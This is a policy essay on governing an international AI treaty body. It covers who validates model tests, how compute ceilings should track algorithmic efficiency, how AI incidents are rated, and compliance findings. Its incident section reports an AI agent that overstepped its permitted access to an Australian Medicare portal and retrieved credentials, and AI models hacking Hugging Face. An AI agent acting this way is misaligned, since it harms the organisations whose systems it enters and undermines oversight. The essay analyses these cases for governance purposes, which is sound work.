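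The main benefit of line-by-line approval is that governments share ownership of the text and find it harder to dispute later. De Pryck notes, however, that after approving the 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming, the United States put on record that its approval was not an endorsement of every finding. It then joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at that year's climate conference. The procedure is also slow for AI, which changes every few months. In March 2023, delegates went through a summary line by line even though much of the text came word for word from the panel's recent reports, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023).

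### The atomic agency's yearly conclusions

Each year, staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) review the evidence on every state where the agency applies safeguards, the checks meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The staff draw their own conclusions, and the Board of Governors, which represents member states, receives them without negotiating each sentence.

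For 2024, the secretariat drew conclusions about 175 of 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The other fifteen had an old form of agreement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The director-general, Rafael Grossi, said the limits of this agreement significantly affected the agency's ability to reach a credible conclusion. The secretariat also distinguishes between levels of assurance. Its "broader conclusion" is that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. In a statement to the board, the EU said the agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63.

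An AI agency should copy the practice of withholding a conclusion. If a developer refuses access to a model, the secretariat should report that it could not complete the test, so that no one mistakes the refusal for a pass.

The board still has influence, mostly over the rules and the questions staff examine. In 2005 it decided that the old form of agreement was a weakness and approved a new text. It can also request a specific assessment, as it did before the director-general wrote the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Whether a state has broken its obligations is a separate decision. A council overseeing AI tests could likewise approve the general method and order extra tests without editing the results. But nuclear measurement is a much older science than AI evaluation, so the IAEA's example is a stronger argument for leaving scores to the staff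 than for leaving them every judgement about danger.

### Testing and publication under Article XIII

The draft by Scher and colleagues is closer to the IAEA than to the climate panel. Article XIII lets the technical body require tests on any model from a declared training run within the treaty's limits. Its officials choose the methods and run the tests at its own facilities or monitored data centres. The tests are mainly meant to show whether limits such as the compute thresholds need to change.

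The technical body may, but need not, tell governments which tests it ran and summarize the results. Governments cannot use a model that another country's developer trained unless the owner agrees, so they could not repeat a disputed test themselves. The article does not require an error range or provide for a repeat test.

The director-general can publish detailed test results if he or she thinks doing so may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from advanced AI. That standard is too narrow for an agency with ordinary supervisory duties. A model that could shut down a power company would justify a public warning even if it did not threaten human survival. The American and Chinese vetoes would be useless once the results were public, and the draft does not require the director-general to wait for the two governments to respond.

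The draft also treats governments unequally. Under Article X, the technical body must pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, without filtering. Each would therefore get full reports on the other's models, while other members might get only a summary.

### Markets and secrets

A finding can do damage even if it binds nobody. Customers may cancel contracts and investors may sell shares, and a company cannot always win them back if the finding is later corrected. Crippa and Bayer cite earlier research showing that reports by international organisations affect markets and the terms on which countries borrow. A test report could also reveal a company's training methods, or help criminals attack a system that its owner has not yet repaired.

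These reasons justify controlling when and how the secretariat publishes, but not letting governments change a score. The secretariat could give the developer and its home government two weeks to point out errors, mark secrets and request a repeat test. It could then publish the score, method and error range to everyone at once, outside trading hours. It would share details of a working attack only with those who could fix the flaw. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA has published regular, detailed reports despite its duty to protect industrial secrets.

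A delay must end automatically, or it becomes a veto. If the affected company needs longer to repair a flaw, the secretariat could withhold the technical details for up to, say, ninety days. It should need a positive vote of the council to keep the score itself secret beyond the two weeks. It should also need one to publish trade secrets or instructions for an attack, because publication is irreversible. If the model is already on sale, the secretariat should warn governments privately on the first day, because users would be at risk during the delay.

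### The grade for each step

The measured result should be final without a council vote. Repeat tests and published corrections are a better remedy for governments than an override, provided the result has no automatic legal effect.

A judgement that a model has a dangerous capability should take effect unless the council overturns it, and should be based on criteria that the council has already approved by positive vote. Those criteria should specify which test setup counts and how to treat uncertainty. Suppose the threshold for a dangerous hacking ability is 75% of tasks and a model scores 70%, with an uncertainty range of 61% to 79%. The model passes if the council chose to use the central estimate and fails if it chose the upper end. Governments should make that choice before they know whose model it affects. If the council later overturns a judgement, it should give its reasons in public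 and keep the score and the secretariat's original reasoning on record.

Any consequence of a test result should need a positive vote from the council, unless the treaty sets another rule for that kind of act, as it might for an emergency pause or a change to a compute threshold. If the treaty automatically bans every model judged dangerous, the ban should not take lasting effect until the council approves it, even if the judgement stands by default.

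## When changes to compute thresholds could apply automatically

Threshold updates are a better candidate for a default rule than most binding acts because a training ceiling loosens while governments are deadlocked. Algorithms improve every year, so developers can train more capable models under the same ceiling, even though no government voted for that. A deadlock over an evaluation finding, by contrast, leaves the model's score unchanged. This holds only if the secretariat can measure the improvement in algorithms and cannot use it to justify any limit it chooses.

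### How quickly a fixed limit loosens

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, using the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It placed the models on one scale of capability, *C*, and assumed that *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the compute used in training and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. It estimated *k* by comparing larger and smaller models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family shared a training method. The average value of *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

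The estimate is very uncertain. Depending on the Llama family, the yearly gain could be anywhere from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the models with the best algorithms, the central estimate rose to 9-fold. Older work found slower progress. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

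If efficiency grows *g*-fold a year, a limit that stays fixed for *t* years becomes *g*ᵗ times looser. The table applies this to four estimates of *g*, including the threefold gain that the November treaty draft uses.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Loosening in 30 days | Loosening in a year | Time until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (Hernandez and Brown) | 4% | 1.7-fold | 8.9 years |
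| 3 (Scher and colleagues) | 9% | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues, central estimate) | 16% | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 9 (Ho and colleagues, best algorithms) | 20% | 9-fold | 2.1 years |

At the central estimate, waiting thirty days for a vote loosens the limit only slightly, but a year of deadlock loosens it sixfold. The last column matters because both treaty drafts let developers carry out any run below 10²² FLOP without telling the agency. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100 processors could finish a run of that size in about a week, and a cluster that small does not have to be in a declared facility. After 2.6 years, the council could no longer restore the limit just by lowering the number, because inspectors would not know where to look.

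Scher and colleagues set the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the ceiling. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, that margin would have lasted about seven months. A treaty signed today with the same ceiling would therefore be looser from the start than its drafters intended.

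A treaty might slow the drift, however. Both drafts restrict research on AI algorithms, and the November draft lets runs above 10²² FLOP use only techniques on an approved list. Experiments also need chips, so cutting research compute could slow progress further. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, if a treaty cut research compute to a tenth but left the researchers at work, progress would continue at about 35% of its old pace, and a sixfold yearly gain would shrink to about 1.9-fold. If it cut labour to a tenth as well, the gain would be about 1.2-fold.

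The drift below the ceiling may also differ from that at the frontier. Many new techniques help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* If the sixfold figure comes mostly from very large runs, it overstates the gain between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

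However, progress can speed up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the organisation's index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The index reflects larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so it does not measure the drift directly. Still, the speed-up is a good reason not to write a fixed yearly rate into a treaty.

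### Whether operations are the right thing to count

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan considers compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. That belief favours his own company, but the lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's models.

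On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the effect on a treaty depends on how much compute dangerous abilities require. The news is less damaging to the two treaty drafts than it sounds, because a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped all of these models unless one used less than a hundredth of 10²⁶. But if the sixfold gain continues, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now will need less than 10²⁴ by the middle of 2029.

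OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a shared measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before any later training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes a comment that it is better than compute alone because so much progress comes from efficiency. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Radar Digital, three successive Claude models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit on loss alone would therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The operation count in the treaty drafts includes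 both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

A developer can also estimate the number of operations before a run starts, and inspectors can check the estimate against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what the trained model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. The agency could therefore keep compute as the legal limit and use tests of finished models to decide when to change it.

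The rules for counting operations need as much protection as the compute threshold. Chips can work faster at lower numerical precision. Both drafts count either the actual operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. If the secretariat could count only the 16-bit equivalent, it could roughly halve the official size of a run in 8-bit arithmetic. That would roughly double the limit for such runs while leaving the stated threshold unchanged.

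### The thirty-day clause

Both drafts let the director-general change a compute threshold for thirty days without the council's approval if inaction would pose a security risk. The same power covers the size of the chip clusters that states must declare and the boundaries of restricted research.

Suppose that on 1 March someone publishes a technique that cuts the compute needed for training to one sixth. The director-general lowers the ceiling that day from 10²⁴ to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so that lawful runs can produce about the same models as in February. Governments then debate the change for a month. Under the September draft, a seven-to-seven vote rejects it. Under the November draft, it fails if either the United States or China withholds approval. In both cases the old ceiling returns at the end of the month. Because the technique is still public, a lawful run at that ceiling can then achieve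 what would have taken six times as much compute in February.

The clause gives governments time to respond to a sudden jump like this one. It helps much less with gradual drift, where a month's delay makes a difference of about 16% and the main danger is that the council never agrees.

The November draft also leaves unclear whether one government could end an urgent change early. The clause on urgent changes provides that they "remain in effect for thirty days" and mentions the members' vetoes only for the approval that must follow, which suggests that no member could end a change sooner. But another clause gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, and the drafters' notes add that its rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". If that veto covers urgent changes, either government could restore the old ceiling within hours, and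 a developer with a run ready to start would have a strong reason to ask for this. The treaty should state that no single member can end an urgent change during the thirty days.

The clause doesn't limit the size or direction of a change. A director-general who decided that waiting was risky could cut the ceiling a thousandfold or, in theory, raise it. It would be safer to let the director-general only lower the ceiling, and to require new evidence before the power is used again. This power should also stay separate from orders to pause a particular run, which affect one developer instead of every state.

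### How the EU and the Montreal Protocol change their limits

The EU already has a default rule for changing a compute threshold. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission must amend that figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Article 97 gives the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three months. If neither objects, the change enters into force.

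Either the European Parliament or the Council of the European Union can block a change to the compute threshold by objecting. Under the EU's founding treaties, an objection requires a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so no single government can block a change. The two bodies amended the AI Act in July 2026 with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* but kept this procedure for the threshold. The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either body objects, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*. Either body can also revoke the power at any time, but changes already in force remain valid (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 97*).

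This is slower than the thirty-day clause, because a change has no effect until the period for objections ends. At a sixfold yearly gain, a limit loosens by about 57% in three months and by a factor of almost two and a half in six. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that updates should keep the threshold singling out the most advanced models. That could mean raising it as ordinary models grow, or lowering it as developers reach the frontier with smaller runs. A comment quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons describes both trends, saying that many models are probably above the threshold while DeepSeek reached the frontier with less compute. The EU can allow this flexibility because a model above its threshold brings its developer extra duties, whereas the treaty drafts prohibit any run above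 the ceiling.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, relies on votes in favour, but the results become binding quickly. Under Article 2, governments can adjust the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed countries that vote. The new limit normally binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice, without ratification. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons by the late 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 changed this to an almost complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the deadline to 1996.

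Governments have made these adjustments by consensus, so the Montreal Protocol provides little evidence about what happens when major powers disagree. Because its secretariat cannot issue a limit that takes effect if governments do nothing, the EU's procedure is a better model for routine updates. So is the International Maritime Organization's, under which many treaty amendments take effect unless enough states object. The Montreal rule suits larger changes that need a vote in favor, because a government that loses the vote cannot opt out. Adding a new chemical, however, requires an amendment that states must ratify, and an AI treaty could likewise require ratification to switch from operations to some other measure.

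### Who gains from a higher or lower ceiling

A default rule for raising the ceiling is much harder to justify than one for lowering it, because a ceiling that is too high may let someone release a dangerous model that nobody can recall. A ceiling that is too low delays developers and costs them money, but only until the council restores it.

If the ceiling can fall by default but rise only by a positive vote, a government that benefits from a low ceiling can let it fall and then block every increase. The treaty should therefore limit how far the ceiling can fall without a vote.

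Raising the ceiling from 10²⁴ FLOP towards 10²⁶ would favour the United States, which has much more computing capacity than China. By extrapolation from the figure in Scher and colleagues, 1,600 H100 processors could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, while a run of 10²⁶ would need 160,000 for the same time. Developers in both countries can manage the smaller run, but the American lead is a large advantage in the bigger one. Lowering the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²³ would change the balance less, since both countries could still reach the limit easily.

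More chips would still help American developers find better algorithms, because they could run more small experiments. Those algorithms become more valuable under a low limit, because every developer has the same maximum number of operations per training run. China might reasonably worry that applying the same limit to everyone would let American companies train better models. The United States could have the same worry about an unusually efficient Chinese developer.

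A lower monitoring threshold would mostly affect countries other than the United States and China. If it fell from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP under the November draft, a university in India or France would need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors for runs it could previously start freely. Such a change could apply by default if it only added a duty to report. If it let the United States and China refuse more runs, it should need a positive vote in a council where the affected countries have seats.

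### A yearly cut with a maximum

The secretariat could measure the yearly gain in efficiency and lower the ceiling to match, up to a set maximum reduction. It could use Hernandez and Brown's approach, which fixes a standard of performance and tracks the compute needed to reach it. The agency could keep a reference model that took 10²³ FLOP to train and, each year, look for the smallest declared run that matched its score. If that run needed only 5 × 10²² FLOP, efficiency would have doubled. The agency would know how much compute each run used, which outside researchers often have to estimate.

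This method would miss techniques that developers kept secret, and the list of approved techniques might limit the gains in declared runs, so the method would tend to lower the ceiling too little. The thirty-day power could cover cases where inspectors found evidence of hidden progress.

On 1 July each year, the secretariat would publish the measured gain *g* with its method and error range. On the following 1 January, the ceiling would fall to 1/*g* of its old value, but never below a third of it. In the six months between, the council could overturn the cut or choose a smaller one. If *g* was 1 or less, the ceiling would not change. Automatic cuts would stop at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the starting level, until the council voted to continue.

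The table shows what happens if the council never votes and the secretariat measures the gain correctly. Each figure is the compute that developers would have needed to match the best lawful run using the starting year's algorithms.

| Years without a vote | Fixed ceiling, gain of 3 | Yearly cut, gain of 3 | Fixed ceiling, gain of 6 | Yearly cut, gain of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
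| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

With a threefold gain, the design holds the real limit steady for two years. With a sixfold gain, the limit loosens, though much more slowly than under a fixed ceiling. Allowing the threshold to be cut to a sixth would prevent this, but measurement errors would then do more damage. If the secretariat measured a sixfold gain when the true gain was 1.7-fold, the real limit would tighten by 72% in a year, compared with 43% if the threshold could be cut only to a third.

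Stopping the automatic cuts at 10²³ keeps the ceiling well above the level that small undeclared clusters can reach within days. Going lower would probably mean declaring smaller clusters and inspecting more buildings, so governments should vote on any further cut. Six months' notice would help developers plan, but it could also lead them to rush to start training runs each December, before the lower ceiling takes effect. The treaty could let a run finish under the old ceiling only if the developer had declared it before the July announcement.

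The measured gain should be final without a council vote, because it is a test result that national institutes could repeat if they had access to the same models. The yearly cut should take effect by default unless overridden, since it applies to every state, follows a formula that governments have already approved and is easy to reverse. An urgent cut should take effect provisionally for thirty days. A deeper cut, any increase, or a change to the formula or the counting rules should need a positive vote.

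## Who should rate the severity of an AI incident

Governments have six months to argue over a yearly cut in the training ceiling, but they want an AI incident rated within days, when the secretariat may know only part of what happened. A rating that fast is feasible if it covers only severity, meaning how much harm the incident did and how close it came to doing more. Establishing why the incident happened and whether a company or government is to blame takes longer.

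Severity is also the easiest of these judgements to leave to a default rule. The same criteria can apply to every state, and a rating assigns no blame. The secretariat can revise a rating when new facts appear, whereas a finding of blame is hard to take back. Aviation already separates investigating causes from assigning blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, investigators study a crash only to prevent another one, and courts deal with liability.

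### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental agent to find how much the Australian government spent per person in Victoria on medicines for skin conditions. The agent had trouble finding the figures and got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

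The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

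About 55 days therefore passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, 29 more before it told Australia, and nine more before the news reached the prime minister's office. A rating system could have shortened only the last two periods, because an incident can't be rated until someone notices it. OpenAI was also slow to detect its models' hack of the AI platform Hugging Face in July, noticing only well after others had contained the attack, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*.

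OpenAI's account of the incident also changed. Its email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials and mentioned one small test file on the server. Its public statement of 28 September said that the model had retrieved credentials and internal files, and named three other Australian bodies whose websites OpenAI's models had accessed. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the statement at length.

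The cause was still in dispute in October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) describes an analysis by the news site The Record, which found that the portal allowed guest access and that the files may have been charts the portal generated on every request. If so, the agent was partly using the portal as it was set up to be used, and some of the blame might belong to the agency that ran it. The Record's analysis did not cover OpenAI's later statement that the model had run commands and retrieved credentials. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that it was unclear whether the event counted as a hack. The secretariat could have rated the event's severity without settling that question.

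### Rating the breach after three days and thirty

Suppose the secretariat must issue a provisional rating within 72 hours and confirm or change it after 30 days. The rating is provisional because the facts are incomplete, and it stays in effect without the council's approval. In the illustrative scale below, each level adds to the duties of the one before.

| Level | What happened | What the rating triggers |
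|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI system exceeded its limits but reached nothing outside the developer | The developer keeps its logs |
| 2 | It entered an outside system without permission but took nothing sensitive | A notice to the affected government |
| 3 | It took credentials or personal data, or entered several organisations' systems | A notice to all members, and a duty to share data with affected governments |
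| 4 | It interrupted an essential service or caused serious injury | An inquiry into the cause |
| 5 | It caused many deaths, or nobody can shut it down | An immediate council meeting |

A near miss should be able to receive a higher severity rating than its harm alone would justify. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Both judgements are reasonable, since the same behaviour could do much more damage in a hospital's control system.

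If the clock had started with OpenAI's email, the provisional rating would have been due on 13 September. Services Australia did not begin to check the report until the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The secretariat would have had only OpenAI's account, which suggested level 2. It would not have known about the credentials or the other agencies, or whether anyone else had used the same flaw. The rating would still have been useful, because the notice would have gone to a government contact on duty instead of a public inbox.

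By the revision deadline of 10 October, the credentials and the number of agencies would have justified level 3. OpenAI had by then also disclosed an incident involving the New South Wales national parks service, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). With a notice to all members, other governments would have known to check their own systems. The research lab Transluce had linked OpenAI to groups of agents that probed one of the Australian agencies and two American websites in May and June. Under the duty to share data, Australia would have received the agent's activity logs, which neither OpenAI nor the government had published by early October.

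The clock should start earlier, when the developer first records the incident. The provisional rating would then have been due on 15 August, 26 days before Australia heard about the incident, and the revision on 11 September. Developers would have to report to the secretariat within a day or so, even if their own investigation had barely begun. OpenAI said it had aimed to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

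Thirty days is a realistic deadline for a revision, though not always for a full explanation. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on the July breach of Hugging Face, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). Until it is revised, a low provisional rating could falsely reassure officials, so the secretariat should publish the plausible range and the missing facts with it. For example, "level 2, possibly 3, because nobody has checked the credentials" would have been accurate on 13 September.

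### Fukushima and the nuclear event scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 1 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The country where an event happens rates it. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator rated the accident at Fukushima Daiichi at level 4 on 12 March, then raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April.

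Part of this delay was unavoidable, because the plant had lost power and instruments and nobody could measure the total release directly. But on 15 March the head of France's nuclear safety authority said publicly that the accident was already at level 6. He had less information than the Japanese regulator but came closer to the final rating. The Japanese regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which gave it a reason to be cautious about bad news. This doesn't prove that the ministry influenced the rating, but a secretariat would not have had the same conflict of interest.

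The low rating did not delay the evacuation. On 12 March, when the official level was still 4, Japan ordered people within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave. Governments use the nuclear scale to tell the public how serious an event is, and emergency measures do not depend on it. An AI agency should likewise let urgent protective steps go ahead without a rating.

### Ebola, COVID-19 and the World Health Organization

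At the World Health Organization (WHO), the director-general decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern, without a vote by member governments. He or she consults the affected country and a committee of experts but can act against the advice of either. In 2022 the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee opposed it.

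The WHO has sometimes been slow to declare an emergency, even though no government can veto the decision. It reported the Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014, and Margaret Chan, then director-general, declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days later. By then, countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths. According to internal documents published by the Associated Press in 2015, senior officials had discussed a declaration in June and worried that it would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. A director-general who depends on governments for access and money can still feel political pressure.

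The WHO declared an emergency faster for COVID-19. It learned of the cluster of cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree, and the Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China. The prompt declaration gave governments time to act but could not make them do so, and many did little until March.

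False alarms also do harm. In 2009 the WHO declared an emergency over swine flu within days of the first reports, and the pandemic turned out milder than many had feared. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger, although an independent review found no wrongdoing. That experience may partly explain the hesitation over Ebola. The director-general also had to choose between declaring a full emergency and declaring nothing, which made every declaration a drastic step. Amendments to the WHO's rules in 2024 added a higher level for pandemics but none below a full emergency. A five-level scale makes it easier to raise a modest alarm early and correct it later.

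The damage from a false alarm depends mostly on what the rating triggers. Suppose only 60% of provisional ratings are right, and waiting for a vote would lose 80% of a correct rating's benefit. With the other illustrative numbers used earlier, a default rule is better if a wrong rating does less than about 2.6 times as much damage as losing a correct one. An unnecessary notice is well under this limit because it takes officials a few days' work, while a missed notice could leave a flaw open to attackers. An unnecessary automatic ban on the developer's products might exceed it.

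### Reporting duties that already exist

No existing AI scale gives governments a common official rating. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has published definitions that separate hazards, which could cause harm, from incidents, which already have. It has separate definitions for serious incidents and for AI disasters, which disrupt a whole community or society. Its monitor collects and classifies incidents automatically from news reports, according to the AI Incident Database. This method doesn't need governments to cooperate, but it would have missed the Medicare breach until journalists learned of it.

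The laws mostly define which incidents developers must report, without rating their severity. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to a severity scale, because its deadlines depend on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, gives developers fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, sets a deadline of 72 hours.

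These definitions leave gaps. California's law covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Medicare breach probably would not have qualified. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, with deadlines, that would explicitly cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until then, companies can largely decide what to report. OpenAI, for example, judged that its agents' activity at one Australian agency did not meet its disclosure thresholds, which it has not published in full.

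### Alert levels between Washington and Beijing

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September has no public alert levels. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a direct way for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not define "serious". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements still left open what counts as serious, who would staff the channel and what should happen after an alert. Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, but the meeting does not appear to have produced agreed alert levels.

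Without levels, each government decides whether its own incident deserves a call, which is also the weakness of the nuclear scale. A rating from the secretariat could give the channel a common trigger, such as an alert for every incident at level 3 or above, and would reduce the need for either side to take the initiative. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in 2023. She thinks they will not talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

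However, 72 hours is far too long if an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, since the affected country might have minutes to decide whether its rival is responsible. It would need to know the rival's intent before the incident's severity. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline through which one government could tell another that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Such messages should go directly between governments, and the secretariat could rate the incident afterwards.

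### Whether governments would report less

Governments may hide incidents if a report leads automatically to an embarrassing rating. They have reason to worry about how other countries will react. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days, and South Africa complained that they were punishing it for good science. The nuclear scale relies on governments to rate their own incidents, which may make it easier for them to take part.

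An AI incident often involves two countries, though, and the one that suffered the harm has good reason to report it. The United States might have preferred to keep the Medicare breach quiet, but Australia would not have. The secretariat should therefore accept reports from victims, developers and outside researchers, just as the WHO's rules have allowed it to use unofficial sources since 2007. The secretariat could then ask the government concerned to confirm the facts. If the government doesn't reply, the secretariat could still issue a rating.

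This helps much less if an incident never leaves a laboratory, because only the developer and perhaps its government may know about it. Protecting people who report is then more useful. The Australian review recommended that the government explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses. An AI treaty could similarly prevent other states from using a report as the only evidence for a penalty, and provide for level 1 incidents to be published without names.

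The secretariat should never raise a rating to punish a late report. Doing so would make the rating reflect blame as well as severity, and would give a government that had already missed the deadline another reason not to report. The agency should treat a breach of the duty to report as a compliance matter. Some governments would probably still conceal near misses, but a council vote on each rating would not solve this, because the council could vote only on incidents it knew about.

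### The grade for each part of a rating

The criteria for each level, and the duties attached to it, should need a positive vote. The severity rating should take effect by default, and the council should be able to overturn both the provisional and the revised rating. If the council changes a level, it should identify the criterion that the secretariat misapplied. A provisional rating should lapse if the secretariat misses the 30-day deadline, so that a guess made in the first three days can't become permanent.

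A notice to governments should be final without a council vote, because nobody can withdraw a warning once governments have read it, and the secretariat can correct any errors. Duties to keep logs and share data with affected governments should apply by default. Sharing trade secrets or attack details with all members should require a positive vote, as with test results.

By default, the secretariat should be able to open an inquiry into an incident's cause, using documents and voluntary interviews, but it should need a positive vote to enter a state's territory without that state's consent. The inquiry's conclusions should have no automatic legal effect. The severity rating should not assign blame to a government or company.

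## Who should decide that a state has broken the rules

A compliance determination assigns blame, unlike a severity rating. It combines four acts: a report of facts, a request for explanation, a finding of breach and a penalty. The secretariat can correct a mistaken report within days. But a mistaken penalty may shut down a country's data centres before it is corrected, and other governments may by then have treated a mistaken finding as grounds for sanctions or an attack.

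### An undeclared run

Suppose electricity records show that a warehouse in a member state used as much power as a data centre for three weeks in March. A former employee tells the secretariat that the building holds 1,600 H100 processors, which would have cost about $50 million in 2025. The state never declared these processors, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in three weeks, three times the treaty's ceiling.

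The report of facts would describe the power use, the employee's account and the calculation. That evidence would not yet be enough to conclude that anyone had trained a model, because running an existing model for its users also takes a lot of power.

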